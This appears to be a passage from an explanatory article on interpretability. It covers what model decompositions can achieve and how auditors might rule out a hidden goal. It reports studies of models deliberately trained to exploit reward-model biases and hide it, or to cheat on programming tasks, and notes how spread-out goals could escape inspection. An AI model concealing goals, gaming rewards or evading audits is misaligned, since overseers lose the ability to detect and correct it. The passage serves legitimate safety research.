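| Steering | A direction with the intended effect, and checks for side effects | Cleaner directions, if it separates concepts that a simple contrast mixes |
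| Editing a stored fact | The weights the model uses for that fact, including any backups | A record of what else those weights do |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | An account of the mechanisms those inputs engage | Predictions for combinations that nobody has tested |
| Ruling out an unknown goal | Evidence that the search would have found such a goal | A way to know what remains unexamined |

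Editing a model requires decomposing it, but not necessarily all of it. The edit that swapped "np" and "pd" in Python code relied on a decomposition for just two phrases. SAEs, by contrast, have done poorly at making models forget things, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's behavior from a single part of its activity. If one direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, even with requests the researchers didn't use to find it. But to predict what the model will do when a request for harmful information is mixed with several other considerations, they would also need to know how the relevant parts combine.

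### Ruling out an unknown goal

One good clue is enough to find a hidden goal, but ruling one out requires a search that would have found it if it existed. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses an audit that never raises false alarms. If the audit detects 90% of such goals, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1.1%. If it detects only half, the chance is still about 5.3%.

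The success rate is hard to estimate because researchers have to measure it on models with deliberately planted goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that automated auditors identified the cause of one such model's misbehaviour more often when they had access to activation descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" were among its 25 highest-scoring words even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication question. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal.

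This is impressive, but the researchers knew the goal when they chose which words to count. A real auditor would have to notice these two words among more ordinary ones and work out what they meant. The signal can also be limited to certain kinds of prompts. In a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were active on ordinary programming prompts but not on other kinds. They were already active after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it was rewarded for cheating, so they may partly reflect those documents.

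In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Nanda suggests the more modest aim of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and relying on other safeguards for the rest. That could make sabotage much harder to hide. However, a method trained on ordinary text would tend to miss goals that affect behaviour only in rare circumstances, so the missing concepts wouldn't be a random sample.

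A complete decomposition would help because an auditor could check every part and know that nothing was left over. Parameter decomposition comes closest to this, since its components add up to the model's weights. But a model whose parts all look harmless could still have a harmful goal, because the goal could be spread over many components that also do other jobs. The small model's choice of "her" after "The princess lost" is spread out in this way. That model's 9,972 components form nearly 50 million pairs alone, so checking every combination isn't realistic even for a model that small.

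A decomposition isn't enough to rule out a goal, but something like one still seems necessary if the evidence is to come from inside the model, because the auditor has to say what the search covered and why the rest doesn't matter. The auditor may not have to explain every part. If the auditor could show that the unread part of the activations can't support planning, finding no harmful plans in the other part would be good evidence that the model isn't planning anything harmful.

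The work on word directions is a first step towards this, since removing these directions badly damages multi-step reasoning. It offers much less reassurance about habits. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring this part of the activations is sufficient, partly because a misaligned behaviour that training had reinforced often enough might run without it, as character counting does. Researchers could test this by training a model to pursue a hidden goal until the behaviour became routine, and checking at each stage whether an auditor who didn't know the goal could still find it.
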